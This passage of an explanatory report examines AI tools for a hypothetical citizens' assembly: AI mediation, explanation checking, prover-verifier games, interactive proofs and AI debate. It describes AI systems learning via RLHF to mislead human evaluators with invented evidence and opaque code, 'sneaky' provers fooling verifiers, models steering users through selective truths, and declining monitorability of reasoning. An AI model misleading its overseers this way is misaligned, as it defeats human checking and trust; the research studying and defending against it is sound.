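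The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. About 89 percent felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values held by people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top even though no one had named those people as experts.

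This result is encouraging for questions that usually divide people. But people may also like a flattering paraphrase of their views, so feeling well represented is weak evidence that the representation is accurate. AI also helped write the cards and the stories, so it could influence which values people recognised and which changes looked wise. The assembly could test this by telling some members the same story in reverse. If they approved of the change in both directions, they would probably be responding to the storytelling.

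### How the Habermas Machine works

Individual answers still leave the assembly with 100 different views. An AI mediator is an AI system that drafts statements a group of people can agree on. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a process for groups of about five people, who never talk to one another directly:

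1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were holding an election. The rule it uses stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
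5. People see the leading candidates and rank them for themselves, which decides the real winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, people rank those, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The designers trained the second model on rankings from earlier participants. They use rankings rather than scores for how strongly people feel, partly because scores would reward exaggeration (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). But a ranking can't distinguish a member who mildly dislikes a statement from one who finds it intolerable.

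*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that people rank only four candidate statements in each round, and the second model predicts their opinions of all the others. If a prediction is wrong, a statement that someone would have strongly supported may be dropped before she sees it. The 2026 essay suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, and asking clarifying questions when a prediction is uncertain. The informative questions described above would be well suited to this.

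### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. For the comparison with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one mediator from each group. Mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement in 56 percent of comparisons and the human mediator's in 44 percent.

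The 56 percent figure is a clear but not huge lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, though people still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The 56 percent figure is therefore evidence about which statements people liked, and doesn't by itself show that the machine represented their views better.

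In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people chose the statement revised using their critiques over the original between 64 and 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred the revised statement only because it came later, after they had put in more effort. To test this, the researchers showed another 245 people two kinds of late statement, one generated using their critiques and one generated without them. People preferred the statements that used their critiques.

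The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage who agreed with a position and the percentage who disagreed, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change.

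People in that comparison could not reply to one another, so it doesn't show whether the AI does better than a real conversation. Opinions also converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won. Private mediation may produce the effect whoever does it, and AI mainly adds speed and capacity. The AI writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

The experiment closest to the invented assembly involved 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and considered nine questions, including immigration, Brexit and the retirement age. The researchers found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers also tested whether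 statements that favoured one side had shifted opinion towards it, and found no significant relationship. But the participants heard no experts and received no factual briefing, which would be a serious gap for an assembly on ageing. The machine doesn't check facts either, so a group that wrongly believed the treatment had no effect on births could agree on a statement that repeated the mistake.

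### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic procedures struggle to achieve broad participation, political equality and good deliberation at the same time. A referendum lets everyone take part and counts each vote equally, but most voters spend little time weighing the arguments. In an online forum, anyone can join in and some people argue carefully, but the loudest or best organised have more influence. A citizens' assembly can combine equality with careful thought, but only among its few members. The country in the ageing case chose an assembly, which excludes everyone who isn't a member.

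An AI mediator might ease the trade-off because it can read far more opinions than a person can, but the designers have tested only small groups. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 essay that a machine that seeks endorsement from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements, since those are the hardest to object to. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions was accurate or included some the AI had made up.

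The essay proposes splitting a large group into tables. With 1,000 people, the machine would first find common ground at each of 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Members could inspect the statements at every level and see where an idea was dropped. Nobody has yet shown that this works with real groups of that size.

Broader participation would not remove the limits on people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI delegates, systems that each deliberate on behalf of one person, but these raise the question of whether a decision is still that person's own.

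Giving everyone one vote also doesn't guarantee equality. If the machine predicts some people's rankings less accurately, their votes count for less in the simulated election. The 2026 essay gives the example of people who don't write in standard English. It also reports that people over 65 were under-represented among the 2,110 participants whose data trained the machine. In an assembly on ageing, that could mean worse predictions for older members. Before relying on the machine, organisers should compare its predictions with members' actual rankings, separately for each age group.

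### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics think the design of the Habermas Machine misreads the philosopher it is named after. Habermas held that a norm is valid if everyone affected could agree to it in a rational discussion, and that their agreement matters because it comes from exchanging reasons. A machine that searches for the wording most people will endorse could produce agreement without much of that reasoning.

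Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can help deliberation but has doubts about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), Volpe's central point is that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal around which deliberation should be organised. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that the generator's design simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. Group members write, rank and criticise, but never have to answer one another's arguments.

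The designers reply that the machine need not force everyone into a single opinion. Their 2024 paper suggests that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a "settled disagreement". The 2026 essay defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would set the agenda for the next discussion, and people would still be free to reject the statement.

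This answers the charge that the machine can only produce consensus. It doesn't fully answer the objection about reasons, because the designers still trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and a careful description of a conflict may win less endorsement than a vaguer statement that hides it. The designers could change that goal, but the experiments so far mostly show how well the machine meets the original one.

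*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) recounts how the political theorists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek responded to criticism of consensus by proposing "meta-consensus", a less demanding kind of agreement. People who disagree about what to do can still agree on which values are legitimate, which beliefs are credible and relevant, or which options deserve consideration. Members of the assembly might disagree about a limit on births, but accept that both the wish for children and the fear of overcrowding are legitimate. They might also agree on a range of population forecasts and on three policies to put to a vote. That would be a good result when people want different things, and the assembly could ask the mediator to aim for it.

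Private mediation also has a social drawback. The 2026 essay acknowledges that members who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that help people accept a decision they voted against. But members who write in private may be more honest. For example, a member who would turn down extra years of life might not want to say so in front of someone whose husband is dying. The assembly could let the machine collect opinions and draft statements, then have members argue about the drafts face to face.

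### Noticing when minority views vanish

A draft can win strong support because it leaves out whatever people disagreed about, so organisers need to look for missing objections. One way is to estimate how much weight a statement gives to the minority. The 2024 study did this by using a language model to place each opinion and group statement on a scale between the two sides of a question. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. The first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, and revising the statements in response to critiques raised it to 0.36.

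That is good evidence against a general tendency to ignore minorities. But an average can hide some groups in which the minority disappeared, and a scale with two ends can't record objections that don't lie on it. For example, someone may support the treatment and object only to the order in which clinics would offer it. Opinions also moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. The original majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

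Zaghouani proposes more detailed checks. His measure of "coverage" compares a draft with each cluster of similar opinions and flags any cluster that no part of the draft closely resembles. "Erasure" does the same for important individual objections. The software multiplies each objection's importance weight by its distance from the nearest clause in the draft. For example, an objection with a weight of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.5 to the nearest clause adds 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 to the erasure score.

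In Zaghouani's invented example, 12 of 200 people in a discussion of transport want vehicles that can take wheelchairs, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". The software flags the weak match, and a member of the group challenges the clause and chooses a more specific wording. Zaghouani would also trace each clause to the opinions behind it by removing those opinions and generating the clause again. If the clause stays the same, the opinions probably had little influence on it.

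Nobody has yet tested the full scheme. Similarity of wording can also mislead. For example, the sentence "The assembly rejects fears about falling births" would closely resemble the objection it dismisses. Zaghouani recommends that people, not language models, judge whether a draft represents everyone fairly.

A view could also get lost if the assembly were divided into tables. Suppose ten of the 100 members think that nobody should get the treatment until poorer countries can have it too. If they all sat at one table, their view would probably shape its statement. If one of them sat at each of ten tables, every table could leave the view out of its statement, and it would never reach the next stage. Organisers should therefore search the original opinions for objections that recur across tables, and carry those forward separately.

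Members can also check the draft themselves before the final vote. Everyone who raised an objection marks the sentence that expresses it. If a member can't find one, the assembly can send the draft back or print her objection beside it.

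## Getting explanations people can follow and checking them

Members now know which questions are theirs to decide and roughly what they want, but they still have to learn what the plan would do. The AI can explain any page on request. Its explanation might convince them that a claim is true, certify the claim, or help them understand it, but it can do one of these and fail at the others.

An explanation convinces people if it makes them more confident in the claim. It certifies the claim if it allows a check that a false claim would probably fail. It gives people understanding if they can apply what they learned to new cases, such as working out how a plan would affect someone the AI never mentioned.

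### Certainty without understanding

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced several mathematical proofs that computers could certify before people understood them. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day, and OpenAI released both versions on 26 October with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

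The same month, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem asks whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions all hold, when each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with *n*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports on his blog (2026) that the new algorithm takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps, which grows slightly more slowly. He adds that researchers were still struggling to digest the earlier results when this one arrived. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

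The simpler proofs gave other researchers an argument they could follow and adapt, though they didn't make the result more certain, because Lean had already checked it. Researchers went from having a checked proof to understanding it in days, while mathematicians expect the same step to take years for the Riemann proof. An assembly can't know in advance whether it will wait days or years for an explanation it can follow.

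A proof checker also certifies only the formal statement it receives. Suppose the AI proves that the pension fund will never run out, but its formal version of the claim assumes that nobody lives past 120. Even if the proof is flawless, the fund could still run out. So someone has to check that the formal statement matches what members think it means.

Value questions have no such checker because people disagree about the starting points. The AI could write "whoever has the least time left should go first" as an axiom, and Lean could certify that this implies the oldest should get the treatment first. A member who prefers a lottery would accept the derivation but reject the axiom. A checker could still help her by showing when two principles the assembly has adopted contradict each other.

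### When training rewards convincing answers

Most claims in the ageing plan have no formal proof, so members would often have to judge them by how good the explanation seems. That is risky if the AI was trained to win people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to get high scores from the second. A model could raise its score by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

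Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

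| Task and source of the training scores | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they had not become lazier. When defending a wrong answer about the stories, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students thought of. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less often.

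Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model wasn't given the stories, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper does not mention it.

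Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It did not return when they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, although that model learned little. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found milder truncation, affecting about a third of the problems. They still think that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

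So the size of the original effect is probably a poor guide to how models behave when they can learn the right answer. But the faulty set-up partly resembles the assembly's position, because an AI trained on members' approval of claims that nobody can check in time would learn mostly what sounds plausible to them.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can instead reward a strong model for solutions that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. Training goes in rounds:

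1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round starts with a fresh copy of each model.

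The verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1, and the game aims for two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and always score 1. *Soundness* means that an incorrect solution always scores 0, even if it comes from a prover trained to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for idealised players, the game has a stable outcome exactly when a verifier and prover can achieve both properties, though real models only come close to achieving them.

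The researchers tested whether solutions that suit a small model also suit people by giving human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When it had trained in the game, the contractors judged its helpful solutions about as well as they had before the prover was trained, and many more of the solutions were correct. The contractors got worse at catching sneaky solutions over the rounds, but that result came from a pilot study with design flaws.

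This clarity came with some loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained in the game solved about 60 percent of problems, compared with 80 percent for the one trained only to be right.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They train the solver only to give correct answers, and the translator to rewrite those answers in a form the verifier can check. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer from the solver look right. In tests with small models, the translated solutions were 56.9 percent correct, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver alone and 22.3 percent for a prover trained in the ordinary game. The last figure may understate how well the ordinary game can work, because Kim and Lee did not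 let the prover reason before writing its proof. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

For the assembly, the translator's version of a pension forecast could be a good certificate even if it had little to do with how the solver made the forecast. But both methods need training problems with known answers, and the results depend on the capability gap. Kirchner and colleagues' game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. The researchers say better settings might fix both problems. An assembly advised by a superintelligence could easily be beyond the lower end of that scale, though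 it is unclear where it would fall.

### Learning concepts from AlphaZero

People can check a solution without learning anything that helps them with the next problem. One way to test whether people can learn a machine's ideas is to use AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the program and taught some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The paper was published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

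AlphaZero has no words for its ideas. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the numbers that the program computes for each position. They looked for directions that gave positions on AlphaZero's chosen line of play a score at least as high as positions on a worse line. If **v** is the direction and **z** holds the numbers for a position, they required

**v** · **z**(chosen line, move *t*) ≥ **v** · **z**(worse line, move *t*)

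at every move *t*. Many of the resulting concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers taught each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions and tested it on new ones. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then dropped another 27.1 percent of the remainder because these fitted human games too well to count as new.

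Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them without any explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
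| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |

Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, and then retreated to the same square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead. A grandmaster described a similar idea from the same concept as useful but "not natural". The player who trained on this concept solved none of four puzzles before training and two of four afterwards.

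This is modest evidence that experts can learn ideas that no person taught the machine. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how much the players learned about particular concepts and how much they began to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise that possibility and call the results a proof of concept. The selection also favoured concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the study can't show whether people could learn the excluded concepts. Conitzer's worry about ideas beyond human reach applies mostly to those excluded concepts.

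The players did not need a definition to use the concepts, and the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Being able to use a concept without defining it might be enough in chess, where a player can soon find out whether an idea works. But a member who had learned to recognise which policies the AI would favour, and could not say why, would have no good way to defend her vote. She would also be learning to agree with the AI, because her answers would be checked against its choices.

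### An AI that keeps track of what people understand

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conversation in which the model works out what a person understands and adapts its teaching. Been Kim, the first author, also worked on the AlphaZero study.

The method has three parts. The model offers help without waiting for the right question, the explanation develops over many turns, and the model tracks what the person knows and misunderstands while the person learns how the model tends to behave. The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. A model teaching chess this way might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional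 play, then choose positional puzzles at the edge of the player's ability.

In the assembly, the AI might notice that a member thinks "halting decline" means nobody will die. It could correct her before explaining pensions, since she would otherwise misunderstand the whole chapter, which a fixed document can't do. But the AI would also be learning what she finds convincing, and it could use this to choose true statements that lead her towards one conclusion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

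They also accept that the method depends on a cooperative model. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that examine a model's internal workings directly. They suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", where researchers alter parts of a model while it explains what is happening. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with the researchers' changes. There are no results yet to show how well this would work.

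Evaluation is difficult because each person's replies shape the explanation, so two members may have very different conversations. The assembly would then have 100 explanations and no common text to argue about. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary after each conversation. The organisers could publish these summaries with the transcripts, so that members could see whether the AI had mentioned a risk to one of them but not to another.

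### Questioning an AI one check at a time

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reached an answer. Members therefore need ways to test a claim that don't depend on the AI's account of its own thinking. In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak verifier test claims from a much more powerful prover by asking questions whose answers it can check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this method to conversations in which a fallible person questions an AI.

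Their running example is a conference timetable that the AI claims has no clashes. The organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, then repeatedly picks an item at random and compares the AI's answer with the original records. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If the organiser carries out the checks correctly, the AI's eloquence makes no difference, because the records show a clash whatever the AI says.

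A review like this has two error rates. The false-acceptance rate is the chance of accepting a false claim, and the false-rejection rate is the chance of turning down a true one. Say that a perfectly executed check would pass a false claim with probability at most *q*, and that the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so a false claim gets through a single check with probability at most

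*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

A true claim passes if the AI gives an adequate answer, with probability at least *a*, and the person then checks it correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a review consists of *n* checks, and the claim must pass all of them, then

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ *q̄*ⁿ

chance of rejecting a true claim ≤ 1 − (*ac*)ⁿ

when the figures are the same in every round.

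Suppose the assembly uses five independent checks on a claim about pensions. Each one misses a false claim 30 percent of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 5 percent of the time, so *q̄* is 0.3 and *ac* is 0.95. A false claim passes all five with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.2 percent. A true claim passes all five with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the assembly rejects it about 23 percent of the time. These probabilities match the limits in the theorem, which also hold when the checks are not independent, as long as each check meets the same standard regardless of the earlier results.

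| Number of checks | False claim accepted | True claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 40% |

More checks therefore aren't always better. If the assembly can tolerate accepting 5 percent of false claims, it should stop at three checks. For a claim that the treatment is safe, it might prefer five, even though it will often have to re-examine true claims. Because true claims can fail, members shouldn't treat a rejection as proof that the AI was wrong. The theorem covers only one review of one fixed claim. An AI that could revise and resubmit a false claim many times would eventually have a good chance of getting a version through. A long plan with many claims raises a similar problem, since two or three out of 1,000 false claims would pass even five checks.

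Checks that miss only 30 percent of false claims may also be hard to find. If a timetable must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a single requirement at random misses the problem 99 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who carries out 90 percent of checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a flawed timetable to 5 percent. A single mistake in thousands of pages would be even harder to find this way.

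The structure of some claims makes small checks much more powerful. Population forecasts, for example, can involve multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If the AI says that matrix A times matrix B equals C, a member can use Freivalds' check. She picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong C at least half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five of these checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong answer below 3.3 percent and the chance of rejecting a right one below 9 percent. Doing the whole multiplication once gives limits of about 6.2 percent for both, because a person is more likely to slip in a long calculation. Zhang and colleagues calculated these limits from assumed rates of human error, not measured ones.

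The researchers ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. On difficult science questions, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Haiku 4.5 checking, answers that the checker accepted without revision were right 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for the rest. When they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, it fooled the checker in 6 to 9 percent of runs. But on a harder set of questions, the same checker accepted 32 percent of false answers and 25 percent of true ones. Asking questions did not help when the checker could not judge the replies. The models did not use the prescribed checks or the rule for adding up evidence, so the simulations don't test the theorem.

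No one has yet tried the full method with people. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they varied widely, and their combined verdicts were unreliable. Having one AI defend its own claim is a form of consultancy, and human judges tend to do worse in consultancy than in debate. Zhang and colleagues also limit the method to claims that are definitely true or false, excluding preferences and contested judgements, so it can help the assembly only with the factual part of its questions.

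### Tests of understanding for the assembly

Members could run these checks on every claim in a chapter and still not know what they were voting for. Asking them whether they understood the chapter would not be enough, because they could feel sure they did and be wrong.

A better test is to have them predict the plan's effects in cases the AI did not discuss. Organisers might describe a teacher who starts the treatment at 58, stops at 70 and then wants to retire, and ask what pension she would get. Staff should be able to work out the answer from the rules in the plan. Organisers should write the cases after the AI has finished explaining, and not show them to the AI, so that it can't coach members. Independent economists should mark any answers that involve forecasts. If the AI marked them, a high score might show only that members had learned to imitate it.

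Members could answer one set of cases before the explanation and another afterwards, as the grandmasters did. The organisers could also give half of them only a plain summary at first, to see whether the AI's explanation adds anything. With 50 people in each half, only a large difference would be clear. Asking members how confident they are in each answer would also help. If they became more confident but no more accurate, the explanation would have convinced them without helping them understand.

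Another test would be to change one of the plan's assumptions. A member who understands the chapter on births should be able to say what happens if people have children as often at 90 as at 30, and which of the plan's limits would then stop working. If she can only repeat that births will stay manageable, she remembers the conclusion but not the reasons for it.

Organisers could also plant mistakes, much as the sneaky prover does. They would take passages that experts had already checked, add a false step to some, and count how often members missed a false step and how often they objected to a correct passage. This would give rough estimates of the two error rates for a single check. If members missed 6 of 20 planted mistakes, the estimated miss rate would be 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. At 54 percent, five checks would let through almost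 5 percent of false claims, about 20 times as many as in the worked example. A superintelligence trying to hide a mistake could probably do it better than the organisers, so the assembly should treat its estimate as optimistic. Organisers would have to tell members beforehand that some passages contained planted mistakes, and correct every one before the vote.

If most members failed the tests on one chapter, the assembly could ask for a different explanation and test them again with new cases. If most still failed, the assembly would do better to refer that question to a procedure with a review date than to vote on an outcome its members could not predict.

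## Setting up a debate between AI systems for a human judge

A human judge who checks claims at random will rarely find the one bad step in a plan of many thousands of pages. In a debate, a second AI tries to find that step and show her where it is. The first AI can then reply, and she has to judge only the point on which the two still disagree.

### The procedure

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

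1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each system gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system whose statements were truer and more useful.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to win as often as possible.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one system predicts that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. Each system replies only to the other's last point instead of listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali,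 so the debate follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments.

A system needs to expose only one flaw in its opponent's case to win. Judges may find this unnatural, because in ordinary debating contests a speaker loses marks for leaving points unanswered. A judge might see one of a system's points refuted and still side with that system because another of its points persuaded her.

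The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep its story consistent with everything the judge might check, while its opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim is true, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, even if both end up defending the same answer. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, similarly assume that the right side generally has more and better arguments, and study which rule for picking the winner best uses that advantage.

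Debate is mainly a training method. Once a system has learned to give answers it could defend, it can answer without a debate. The assembly would also want to watch live debates about disputed claims, but a guarantee about what training rewards doesn't automatically apply to a single debate in front of one audience.

### What debate could settle in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as the question gets longer. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square.

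NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether 500 talks can fit into a timetable without clashes. Finding such a timetable may be very hard, but checking one is easy. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every question in NP and probably much harder ones, such as who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

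Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program, *H*, that never makes a mistake. A judge who sees one system's answer and its supporting proof can settle questions in NP. Adding an opponent makes the test stricter, because the first system must now find a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, the correct answer to question *q* is "yes" exactly when

∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …) = yes

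In words, the first debater can make an opening statement and then answer every possible reply in a way that leads the judge to say yes. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such debates settle every question in PSPACE.

The proof assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The result shows that a debate can settle questions beyond the judge's own ability, provided the judge is reliable on the small questions that remain at the end.

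### One path through a million steps

Suppose the ageing plan gives a total for next year's pensions, covering 1,048,576 retired people. The number of people is 2²⁰, so it can be halved 20 times. One system, the defender, says the total is right, and the other, the challenger, says it is wrong.

The defender splits the list of people in half and gives a subtotal for each half. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the challenger points to it. The defender splits that half into two groups of 262,144 people, and the dispute continues this way. After 20 splits, one retired person is left. The judge looks up her record, applies the plan's pension rule and checks whether the defender's figure is correct.

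The judge has done 20 additions and worked out one pension, rather than working out a million pensions. An honest defender can't lose because all its subtotals are right, while a dishonest defender will lose to a competent challenger because a wrong total always leaves a wrong subtotal to attack. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge needs to read. They define "debate query complexity" as the fewest bits the judge must read, across the question and the debate, to decide correctly. For a computation of *s* simple logical operations, each with two inputs, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. The defender writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger names one that doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one operation out of 1,048,576 takes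 20 bits. The judge reads that name, the operation's result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

They also prove that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Reading a bit is also much less work than making a human judgement. A judge can read 23 bits in seconds, but might need an afternoon to decide whether one unusual career qualifies for a full pension. They leave open how to count questions about human values.

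### Flaws that neither side can find

The pension debate works because the challenger can do the sums itself and see which half is wrong. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate efficiently. Say that one of 1,048,576 steps is false, and the challenger knows the conclusion is wrong but not where the mistake is. It has to guess at each split, and 20 correct guesses in a row happen about once in a million debates. The judge could check 100 steps at random, but the chance of finding the flaw would be only

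100 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01 percent

For an even chance, the judge would have to check 524,288 steps.
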